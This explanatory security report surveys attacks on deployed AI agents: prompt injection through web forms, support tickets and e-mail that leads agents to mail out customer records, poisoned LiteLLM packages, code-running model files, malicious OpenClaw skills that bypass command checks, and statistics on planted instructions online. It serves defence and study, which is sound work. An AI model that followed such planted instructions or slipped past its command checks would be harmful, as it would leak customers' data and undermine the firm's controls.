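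Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025, Salesforce had re-secured the domain and restricted its agents to trusted URLs.

This blocked one way to extract data, but attackers could still plant instructions through the form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports on PipeLeak, an attack in which the firm Capsule Security also planted instructions through a public Agentforce lead form. An employee's request again started the agent, but this time the agent sent the data by e-mail, which a restriction on web addresses doesn't cover. According to the news site Claw Times, Salesforce then made human confirmation the default for agents' e-mail actions.

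Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, uses a true event trigger: submitting a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform, started an agent built with Copilot Studio. Text planted in the form could make the agent's connected actions send customer data to the attacker's e-mail address, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.5, lower than ForcedLeak's, although this attack required no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft knew of no real attacks. It released a patch in January 2026, but Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully stop data from leaving.

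A support-ticket page works the same way as these forms. A planted ticket takes effect at once if the firm has set an agent to run when new tickets arrive, but if staff can only question an agent about tickets, it has no effect until a question leads the agent to read it.

### Incoming mail

The closest match to the parcel firm's mailbox is a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. Microsoft presented it as a model example. Any incoming e-mail started the agent. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes attacks on a simplified replica, which had a file of account managers, access to Salesforce records and permission to send mail.

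The researchers first got the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools. Using these names, they wrote one e-mail that made it return the full contents of a file and another that made it return dozens of customer records. The agent sent each answer without any action by an employee. An agent that answers its own mail therefore lets an attacker see what worked and adjust the next message, which the memory attack by Zhang and colleagues did not allow.

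Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, paid $8,000 and fixed it on 24 April. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises planted instructions. The original e-mails stopped working, but such a filter doesn't change the agent's permissions, and Zenity expects other wordings to get through.

The reviewer in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) found this report sobering, despite generally distrusting security firms' reports because so many exaggerate. The evidence is limited because it comes from a replica, whereas McKinsey's own agent drew on several databases and may have had controls that Zenity didn't reproduce. However, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on its platform, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to the replica.

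### File uploads and message queues

Gurple lists two further triggers: file uploads that start indexing and messages that an attacker inserts into a queue. There is much less public evidence for these two.

When someone uploads a document to a storage bucket, a handler may add it to the index automatically. Indexing doesn't require a model to choose an action, so a planted instruction usually has no effect until a retriever finds it. It can take effect immediately only if the handler also sends the new file to an agent to summarise or sort. An upload trigger still helps the attacker, because it puts the document in the index within minutes and before anyone has reviewed it.

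eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes the nearest real case, in which researchers uploaded a malicious image to a forum running the Discourse software. The image exploited a software flaw, and from there the researchers got through OpenAI's login system to a connected Codex account and an internal code repository. The attack didn't involve indexing, and because it used no planted instruction, a filter for prompt injections would have found nothing. A handler has to open a stranger's file before any model reads it, and the program that opens it can be the weak point.

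Gurple names the attack on queues but gives no example, and Dehghantanha lists an open message channel with weak authentication as a condition for attacks between agents. In the demonstrations above, the attackers caused an ordinary event through a public channel and let the system create the message. Writing to the queue directly is harder because it normally requires a stolen credential or an exposed queue.

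An attacker who put a forged event directly in the queue would skip every check that runs before it. The parcel firm's mail server rejects spam and might add a field to each event marking the sender as verified. A forged event could include that field with any customer's name, and the handler would have no way to detect the forgery. The firm can reduce this risk by letting only the mail server write to the queue and by having it sign each event. As with agent cards, the signature would not show that the content of the e-mail is trustworthy.

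### Controls on triggers

Restricting who can start the agent is the simplest measure. Zenity advises listing the exact addresses that may trigger a mailbox agent, and GitHub projects can keep the default setting, which lets only people with write access trigger the agent. This works for an internal mailbox but not for the parcel firm's, which has to accept e-mails from strangers. The firm can instead limit the number of e-mails per sender and the total it spends on model calls in a day. However, an attacker can get around the first limit by using many addresses, and can shut out customers by using up the daily budget. E-mails above the limit should therefore go to clerks instead of being lost.

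Separating reading from acting gives stronger protection. This is fairly easy in event-driven systems, where engineers can put a second queue between the two jobs. At the parcel firm, the quarantined model from the CaMeL example would run in the first handler, under an account with no access to refunds or outgoing mail. A second handler would do the checks and pay the refunds. OpenAI's repair of its issue labeller follows the same idea.

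Short-lived credentials help when an agent publishes a token, as the Gemini agent could have done with its keys. If the token expires after ten minutes, a thief has only ten minutes to find and use it. Daelman also recommends limiting the network addresses from which a GitHub token works. Short-lived credentials would not have stopped Zenity's attack, because Zenity never stole a credential. The agent fetched the records itself, in seconds, with a valid login. A narrower credential would have helped, for example one that the handler requests for each e-mail and that opens only the records of the customer concerned.

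Requiring approval before outward actions covers the remaining cases, provided that the firm includes every channel through which data can leave. In these demonstrations, data left through e-mails, a web address, a public comment and an edited bug report. The clerk has to see the full text and the recipient, and the system has to send exactly what the clerk approved. Otherwise the content could change after approval, as the issue did after its assignment. If an attacker triggers 2,000 requests overnight and each takes 30 seconds to check, the clerks face almost 17 hours of work and are likely to read the last requests less carefully. Ordinary code should therefore reject whatever it can, such as refunds for parcels that the records show as delivered, before a request reaches a person.

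## Incident reports: compromised packages, model files, add-ons and databases

The demonstrations on deployed products came from researchers, who normally stop before doing harm, whereas incident reports describe real attacks. These reports are usually reliable about the order of events, because package registries, code repositories and servers keep timestamps. They are less reliable about who was affected, because victims may not have noticed the attack, and about causes, because the company writing the report may still be investigating. After an attack in October 2026, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, warned that some of what their company had believed in earlier updates had turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

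### How a component arrives already trusted

Suppose the parcel firm adds a library that lets its assistant switch between model providers. The library reaches customers in five steps.

1. The library's maintainers write the code, and an automated build pipeline packs it into a release.
2. The pipeline uploads the release to a public registry, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI).
3. The parcel firm's build machine downloads the release, along with every other package that the library depends on.
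4. The build machine packs everything into a container image.
5. The production servers run the image, with access to customer records and the refund tool.

If an attacker controls either of the first two steps, the firm's own machines carry out the rest. In production, the malicious code has the same rights as the rest of the assistant. It may also run as early as step 3, on a build machine that often holds the passwords for publishing and deploying the firm's software.

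### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the second version contained a startup file that ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers, it also read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine.

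FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, discovered the attack partly by luck. An MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and pulled in the new version. A bug in the malware then made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machine. Without that bug, the malware might have stayed online much longer.

Published accounts disagree even on the basic figures.

| Source | Time online | Downloads of the malicious versions |
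|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | – |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI runs the registry, but FutureSearch counted from PyPI's public download logs, so neither figure is easy to dismiss. Much of the difference in downloads comes from the different lengths of time reported, since PyPI's figures work out to about 780 downloads a minute and FutureSearch's to about 1,020. LiteLLM tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which is sensible while the end time is in dispute.

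Download counts also don't measure the number of victims, because one build system may download the same package many times a day. FutureSearch equates 23,142 installations of version 1.82.8 with 23,142 separate environments, but a download log can't establish that.

The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. According to The Hacker News (2026), stolen credentials had not been fully replaced, and attackers still had access to Aqua's systems. On 19 March they changed the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's component for GitHub workflows, so projects that requested any of those versions received malicious code. PyPI traces the LiteLLM upload to an API token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM, in an account last updated three days after the attack, said only that it believed Trivy was the source.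 The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, and the public source code on GitHub never contained the malware.

### Who the March victims were

In August, security firms published analyses of the stolen files. GitGuardian (2026) reports that one archive held 433,909 files, and that researchers at Hudson Rock had linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 organisations. SOCRadar (2026) describes a five-day collection that began with Trivy and ended with the malicious LiteLLM versions, and reports that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the data before those versions appeared. If that is correct, GitGuardian is wrong to attribute the loss to "one 40-minute window", and only about 125 organisations first appeared after the LiteLLM upload, although some of the others may have lost more through LiteLLM.

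The archive also doesn't reliably identify whose credentials were exposed. Many records contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so nobody can warn the organisations concerned. In one record, an e-mail address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the breach was in a subsidiary's systems. The Hacker News stresses that an organisation's presence in the data doesn't establish that anyone used its credentials.

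Mercor was the first organisation to confirm a breach, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor recruits experts who produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a report that Meta suspended its work with the company.

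Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* repeats that number from the company's statement, but a single victim is poorly placed to know how many others there are. The best-documented loss in the wider campaign, about 91.7 gigabytes from a European Commission cloud account, came through Trivy, so it is not evidence about LiteLLM.

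### LiteLLM, October 2026

The second compromise has a clearer cause, because Jensen and Wang, who work for LiteLLM, reconstructed it from their company's records.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file exposes the master key to LiteLLM's agent platform in a public repository. The team removes the file but never revokes the key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
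| By 21 October | The attacker runs altered workflows that steal the tokens of two engineers. |
| 21 October, 11:40 UTC | LiteLLM's release pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM notices the release. |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release is frozen. |
| 14:20 | The container images are gone from the public registries. |

The attacker first tried to change the release repository through an ordinary proposal, but couldn't get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and make the pipeline build from a malicious repository instead.

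A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token for each role. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to be less conspicuous in the logs.

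The security firm Wiz estimated that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins. This fits LLMjacking, in which thieves run models on someone else's account and the owner is billed. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

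LiteLLM locked its registries, removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began replacing all its credentials. GitGuardian advises users to rebuild affected machines and not to start Python on them, even to check for the malware, because starting Python runs the malware.

### What was specific to generative AI

Most steps in both attacks could have been used against any popular library. The attackers stole credentials, published a package and used it to steal more credentials. Neither attack required a model to misinterpret an instruction. Generative AI mainly made the target more valuable, because a gateway holds keys to many model providers. The October malware queried the database where LiteLLM's proxy stores those keys.

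The October attack also exploited poor protection around LiteLLM's own coding agents. The exposed key gave access to an experimental platform where these agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories. They needed only limited rights for that, but the platform held a token with the full powers of the organisation's owner. The attacker could take the token without having to deceive an agent.

On 11 May 2026, the security firm Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them Mistral AI's library, according to LiteLLM (2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral's service over the web and doesn't install Mistral's package. This is some reason to have fewer dependencies, although a firm that writes its own code instead has to maintain it.

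### Model files that run code

The parcel firm's downloaded model is a file, and loading some kinds of model file can run a program. Python developers have long saved objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list" or "add these numbers". One instruction tells Python to find a function by name and call it, which is useful for objects that plain lists can't describe. An attacker can name a function that starts another program while the file is loading. The model may work normally afterwards.

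Safetensors, a newer format than pickle, has no instruction for calling functions. The file begins with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader only copies them into memory. Some loaders still accept pickle files but refuse to call any function outside a short approved list. This is safe only if no function on the list can be misused and the loader has no flaw that lets other functions run.

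Using safetensors doesn't make the whole download safe. Some models come with extra Python code to support an unusual design, and that code can do whatever the pickle file could. A backdoor trained into the parameters also survives the change of format, because it consists of ordinary numbers. The parcel firm could accept only safetensors files, refuse bundled code, and convert any older model on an isolated machine with no credentials.

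### Skills and other add-ons

A malicious add-on for an agent can attack through its text as well as its code. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages on its user's computer. Users extend it with skills, many of them from the public registry ClawHub. Each skill has an instruction file in plain language, which OpenClaw adds to the context when a session starts. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that the agent treats these files as a trusted source of instructions. An attacker who writes a skill therefore gets a trusted place in the context, which an attacker sending an e-mail would have to trick the software into granting.

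Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that worked as a dropper, a first stage that brings in the actual malware. It operated entirely within the model's context and bypassed the software that checks OpenClaw's commands. They conclude that none of the agent's rules for running programs covers this route. Unlike the LiteLLM malware, the attack depends on a model that follows instructions, so it is specific to generative AI.

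Their wider count puts the case in proportion. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the components | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels for incoming messages | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
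| All other parts | 114 | 24.3% |

Many of these flaws are familiar. In the message channels, for example, the software often identified permitted senders by a field that the sender could change. The 28 advisories on plugins and skills report weaknesses, so they don't show how many malicious skills were in circulation or how many people installed one.

A legitimate add-on can also bring in a malicious component, as the MCP plugin at FutureSearch did. Carefully reading that plugin's tool descriptions would not have revealed the malware, because it was in a package the plugin depended on.

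### Databases that hold the prompts

The March malware collected database passwords, and many records in the stolen archive contain passwords that still worked. The reported harm is theft. But if a database holds an assistant's instructions and the stolen password allows writing to it, whoever has the password can also change what the assistant does.

Suppose the parcel firm stores its system prompt in the same database as its customer records, and the assistant logs in with an account that can edit both. An attacker who has the account's password adds a sentence about refunds to the prompt. The firm has released no new code, so its pinned versions, signatures and package scans show no change. In an ordinary shop system, the same access would let an attacker alter orders or prices, but here one changed row can affect every decision the assistant makes.

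The firm can give the assistant's account read-only access to prompts and let only a separate account, used solely by the deployment process, edit them. It can also keep the approved prompt in its code repository and have ordinary code compare its hash with that of the prompt in the database before each conversation. The firm has to store the reference hash outside the database, or the attacker will change that too.

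Passwords and keys can also end up in unexpected places. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom content checks could cause its software to copy API keys into spending logs and monitoring traces. Anyone allowed to read those records could have used the keys. No attacker was involved, but a firm that treats its logs as harmless would have exposed the keys to far more people than have access to its password store.

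### Pinning and waiting

FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the malicious March versions. Only 209 were pinned to a safe version, meaning they requested that exact version instead of the latest. Another 74 set an upper limit that excluded the malicious ones.

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. A project that had made its lock file before the attack, and didn't update it during those hours, was safe. The lock file doesn't protect people who install the project as a library, because their software selects versions separately.

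LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, so the March attack did not affect it. In October, the malicious release itself went out as container images, and some users received it through labels such as "latest", which the publisher can move to a new image. Even a label with a specific version number can be moved, as happened with Trivy. PyPI therefore recommends that developers pin workflow components by the hash of the code.

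Another option is to delay installing new releases. An installer with a three-day cooldown ignores any release less than three days old, and would have skipped all three malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises installing known fixes immediately. It also relies on somebody noticing the malware before the cooldown ends. FutureSearch noticed the March attack because it had installed the release straight away. Less noticeable malware could go undetected for longer than three days, especially if everyone waited.

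### Signing

FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack. With this system, PyPI accepts uploads from a project's approved build workflow, which uses short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token that someone can steal. The argument is sound for March because the attackers uploaded the packages without going through the workflow. LiteLLM adopted the system after the attack and planned to run security scans and publishing in separate environments, which would keep a compromised scanner away from publishing credentials.

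In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. The signature would have passed a customer's check, because it proved only which pipeline had produced the release. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, which leaves one less secret to steal but wouldn't stop an attacker who again controlled the pipeline. Requiring approval on a physical device would be a better barrier, if nobody could switch the requirement off from an ordinary account.

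### Inventories and scanning

A component inventory (or software bill of materials) lists every package in a system, including those that other packages brought in. It shortens the search for a compromised package after an attack, though it can't keep malware out. According to SOCRadar, LiteLLM could be installed through agent frameworks and tools such as DSPy, CrewAI and MLflow, so a developer might have had it without choosing it. An inventory of production servers alone would have missed the plugin in an engineer's editor and the build machines, where attackers got much of the data they collected in March.

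GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, recommends a second inventory that records where each credential is, who owns it and what it gives access to. With this list, a firm can start replacing keys within minutes of an attack, but it still has to finish replacing them. LiteLLM had listed the master key for revocation in May, and both the October attack and the Trivy compromise resulted from an incomplete clean-up.

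Automatic scanners have trouble with new malware because many of them look for known faults. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a Tencent scanner with more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI components. Such rules are fast and precise at finding old versions with published flaws, but nobody has written a rule for a malicious release that is ten minutes old. AI projects also number their versions irregularly. The model-running program llama.cpp, for instance, uses build numbers such as b7824, which a tool that expects the usual format can misread.

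Yang and colleagues use a language model to check MCP servers and skills for hidden instructions and excessive permissions, because plain-English instructions to an agent can't be assessed with a fixed rule. The model could follow an attacker's instructions while checking them, so the scanner treats everything it examines as untrusted. Attackers could reach a publishing token from the pipeline where Trivy ran, even though Trivy did not have this weakness. The parcel firm should run its own scanners in an environment that holds no valuable credentials.

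## Counts: incident databases, live traffic, internet scans and the research literature

Different sources can report different but correct figures for the same attack, so calling an entry point "common" means little until the reader knows what each source counted. Suppose a thief sends the parcel firm's mailbox 2,000 e-mails with the same planted sentence, and the assistant pays three refunds. The maker of the firm's e-mail filter counts 1,900 attacks, because the filter flagged that many e-mails. An incident database counts one if the firm publishes the case and none if it doesn't. A search of public web pages finds nothing, because the sentence appeared only in e-mails. A researcher who later rebuilds the attack in a laboratory adds one paper to the literature.

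### OWASP's incident data

For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with incident data. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its classifiers could categorise 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075 (14%) lacked enough detail. The votes counted for three quarters of the weight and the incident data for one quarter, because the project's leaders feared that a single noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

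The vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Much of the incident data may therefore involve no attacker or entry point.

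The final list can't be a simple weighted average of ranks. Prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better, so a category ranked second on both measures would have beaten it with a score of 2. Sensitive information disclosure seems to be such a category, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that its vote and incident results match closely, but it still placed below prompt injection. OWASP's leaders say the incident data can move an entry by a tier when the gap is wide, which suggests that the data changes the ranking less than a weighted average would.

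"Incident" is also an imprecise term for much of this material. A vulnerability database gives each product flaw one entry, whether a thousand attackers used it or none did. EchoLeak, which has no known victims, would count as much as a malicious package installed on thousands of machines.

### Why the record contains so few prompt injections

OWASP argues that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which, according to Invicti, the project calls the "defense effect". The mechanism is plausible, but OWASP could have kept prompt injection in first place whatever the data showed, because it treats a low incident count as evidence of defensive effort and could have treated a high one as evidence of danger. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.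 That is compatible with OWASP's explanation only if the protection comes mainly from the software around the model.

There are at least three rival explanations, which lead to different predictions. Firms may keep successful attacks private or never notice them, the databases may be a poor place to look for prompt injections, or real attacks may be rare.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
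|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many attempts, with most successes at poorly defended firms | Logs of blocked attempts; decoy assistants with and without protection |
| Under-reporting | Many successes that nobody has published | A confidential survey of randomly chosen firms, with an audit of their logs |
| Poor fit with the databases | Published cases that are missing or filed under another category | A check of known cases against OWASP's 6,639 records |
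| Real rarity | Few attempts, even on unprotected assistants | The same decoy assistants |

The log audit matters because a survey can find only the attacks that firms know about. Investigators could also estimate the number of hidden cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose vendors' security notices contain 200 prompt injection cases, incident responders' private files contain 150, and 15 cases are in both. The notices then include a tenth of the responders' cases. If they also include a tenth of all cases, the total is about 200 × 150 / 15 = 2,000. Famous cases are more likely to be on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

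Poor fit is the easiest of the three to support with known cases. Sentry declined to fix the root cause of agentjacking, and after the attack through an instruction file, Forever Security argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch. A vulnerability database has no natural place for an attack in which every product works as designed. Where an entry exists, its category may not show that the attack used injection. A classifier could reasonably file EchoLeak under prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or improper output handling, and only the first would add to the disputed count.

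None of this rules out the defence effect or the possibility that the attacks really are rare. To check, OWASP would need figures for attempts as well as successes, and those come from live traffic.

### Detections in live traffic

Firms that screen prompts for their customers can see attacks that never reach a public database. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly level. By May, long payloads made up nearly 1% of observed prompts, according to the company's summary.

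Check Point treats this as a sign of indirect prompt injection because long payloads are more typical of attacks through web pages, documents and tool results. The inference is reasonable but loose, since a three-page jailbreak pasted into a chat window would add to the figure and a one-line instruction in a calendar invitation would not. The most common goal in the attacks that Check Point reviewed in late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, which curious users attempt as well as people who want to steal it.

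It is also unclear what the 1% is a share of. The report's chart plots separate median detection rates for short and long payloads. If the 1% is a share of long prompts only, and one prompt in ten is long, those detections amount to 0.1% of all prompts.

False alarms could change the counts even more. If a detector flags 10,000 of a million prompts (1%), catching every real attack but also flagging 0.5% of harmless prompts, about half of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

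| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a malicious instruction | 5,025 | 5,025 |
| Harmless | 994,975 | 4,975 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Because harmless prompts outnumber malicious ones by about 200 to 1, almost half of the detections would be false even though the detector judges 99.5% of harmless prompts correctly.

The fivefold rise limits this argument. If detections neared 1% in May, they were at about 0.2% in March, so the false-alarm rate in March was at most about 0.2%. If it stayed at or below that level, at most about a fifth of the detections in May were false. False alarms could make up half of them only if the detector became less accurate within two months.

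That could happen without any change to the detector. Check Point notes that prompts grew as agents became more common, because agents add whole web pages and documents to them. If a detector checked each passage separately and wrongly flagged 0.2% of passages, a prompt with one passage would have a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt with five would have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.998⁵). In this extreme case, longer prompts would produce the whole rise without any attacks.

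A small manual check could estimate what share of the detections are genuine. If people read 200 randomly chosen detections and found 100 of them genuine, the true share would probably lie between 43% and 57%. The estimate would cover only attempts against Check Point's customers and wouldn't show how many succeeded.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Public web pages are easier to study because anyone can repeat the search. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They got 27,860 matches, many of them from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. 12,075 matches remained after checking, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website), or about one page in 124,000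 and one host in 87,000.

The researchers found a further 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Those searches returned only pages that matched a phrase, so they can't show how common such pages are. Check Point's report nevertheless attributes all of the roughly 15,300 cases to the scan of 1.2 billion addresses.

Even within Common Crawl, the answer depends on the unit.

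| Who wrote the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 (63%) |
| The owner of content on another's platform, such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 (9%) |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 (28%) |

Users wrote under 2% of the instructions, but those instructions appeared on 28% of the affected hosts. A site operator can add an instruction to thousands of pages by changing one setting, whereas a commenter has to post each one. For the parcel firm, whose assistant reads carriers' pages, the number of sites where strangers managed to post an instruction is more useful than the number of instructions they posted.

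Operators sent 5,408 of the instructions in HTTP headers, technical lines that a web server sends along with a page. An assistant that receives only the page's text would not see them. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as genuine without checking it, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They call this conservative, but skipping the check can only raise the count.

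Most of these instructions have aims other than theft. Across all three sources, about 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of all cases. The most common, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts, is an instruction to return random numbers.

Models also rarely follow these instructions. In 5,200 trials, researchers asked 13 models to summarise affected pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% when models received the page with its structure, which helps them recognise that a sentence came from a hidden comment, for example.

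A search for known phrases will miss attacks in new words and planted claims that contain no instruction. It would probably have missed Pasquini's false diagnoses, which fooled monitoring agents far more often than open commands did. Check Point also describes the Pravda network, which published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread pro-Russian narratives into AI systems. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated those narratives about a third of the time. Counting false claims as well as commands therefore raises the total from about 15,000 planted texts to millions.

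Google also searched Common Crawl, using Gemini to sort the matches by intent before people reviewed them. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, so it doesn't cover e-mail or the places where a targeted attack is most likely.

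The security firm Forcepoint confirmed ten cases aimed at fraud, data destruction or stealing API keys, according to Check Point. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint suspects organised tooling because several domains shared the same templates. Shared templates are weak evidence of this, since people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another, as the 54 templates show.

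So far, the web searches are the best evidence that attacks are actually rare. They found few recognisable serious attacks on the public web, which is the only place anyone can search.

### Links that write the user's message

A website can also put an instruction into the user's own message. Most major assistants accept links that open a new conversation with the text filled in. Some sites use such a link for a "Summarize with AI" button and add to the summary request an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

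Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools let a site's owner add such a button about as easily as any other plug-in, which helps explain why companies in more than a dozen industries had one.

The figure of fifty counts different texts. It doesn't measure how many e-mails carried them, how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot. The review covered links in e-mails, so it would also have missed buttons that people found only by browsing.

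OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports more than 50 companies, but its AI-generated summary seems to give the number of prompts as the number of companies. Counting affected companies from the database would overstate this case by more than 60%, while counting entries would treat all the prompts as one incident.

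The case is also hard to assign to a single entry point. A third party writes the instruction, it arrives through the user interface as a user's message, and it takes effect later from memory, so a count by channel could put it under websites, chat or storage. The parcel firm's chat window could avoid this kind of attack by ignoring any text that a link supplies, or by waiting for the customer to press "send".

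### Exposed servers and weak components

Internet scanners count machines that respond to requests from strangers. Check Point cites an estimate of roughly 300,000 internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. A flaw called "Bleeding Llama" let outsiders read prompts and keys from these servers with a few API calls. If the parcel firm ran its model on such a server, a stranger could also send prompts directly to the model, bypassing the filter and system prompt in the orchestration code.

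Internet scans can overstate the number of potential victims. A server that answers may run a patched version, hold nothing of value or be a researcher's decoy, and a scan may count a machine twice if its address changes. Scans can also undercount AI servers. Yang and colleagues at Tencent explain that the usual databases for recognising software have few entries for AI servers, so a general-purpose scanner can find a machine without identifying what it runs.

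For actual attacks, Check Point cites the monitoring firm GreyNoise, which recorded about 91,000 sessions probing language-model deployments in one quarter. These sessions show that people are looking for such servers. Dividing the total by 300,000 servers would not give a reliable rate of probes per server, because GreyNoise could count only the sessions it observed and a single attacker with a script can start thousands.

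Other scans examine components before anyone attacks them. Check Point found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers, and 70% of 221 OpenClaw skills requested more credentials than they needed. These percentages depend on the scanner's definition of a weakness and on how its operator chose the sample.

In one Check Point scan, the count of exposed packages depended heavily on how strictly exposure was defined. Claude Code saves the commands a developer has approved in a local settings file, which developers sometimes publish by accident. Check Point found this file in 428 of about 46,500 published code packages (0.9%). Only about one in 13 of those files, or roughly 33 packages (0.07% of the total), contained working credentials that an attacker could use immediately. Nobody has counted how many attackers used them.

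### Which entry points researchers study

The research literature gives yet another ranking. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 papers on attacks against agents by entry point.

| Entry point | Papers | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational input | 42 | 56.8% |
| Tool responses | 24 | 32.4% |
| Environment observations | 20 | 27.0% |
| Retrieved documents | 17 | 23.0% |
| Messages between agents | 5 | 6.8% |

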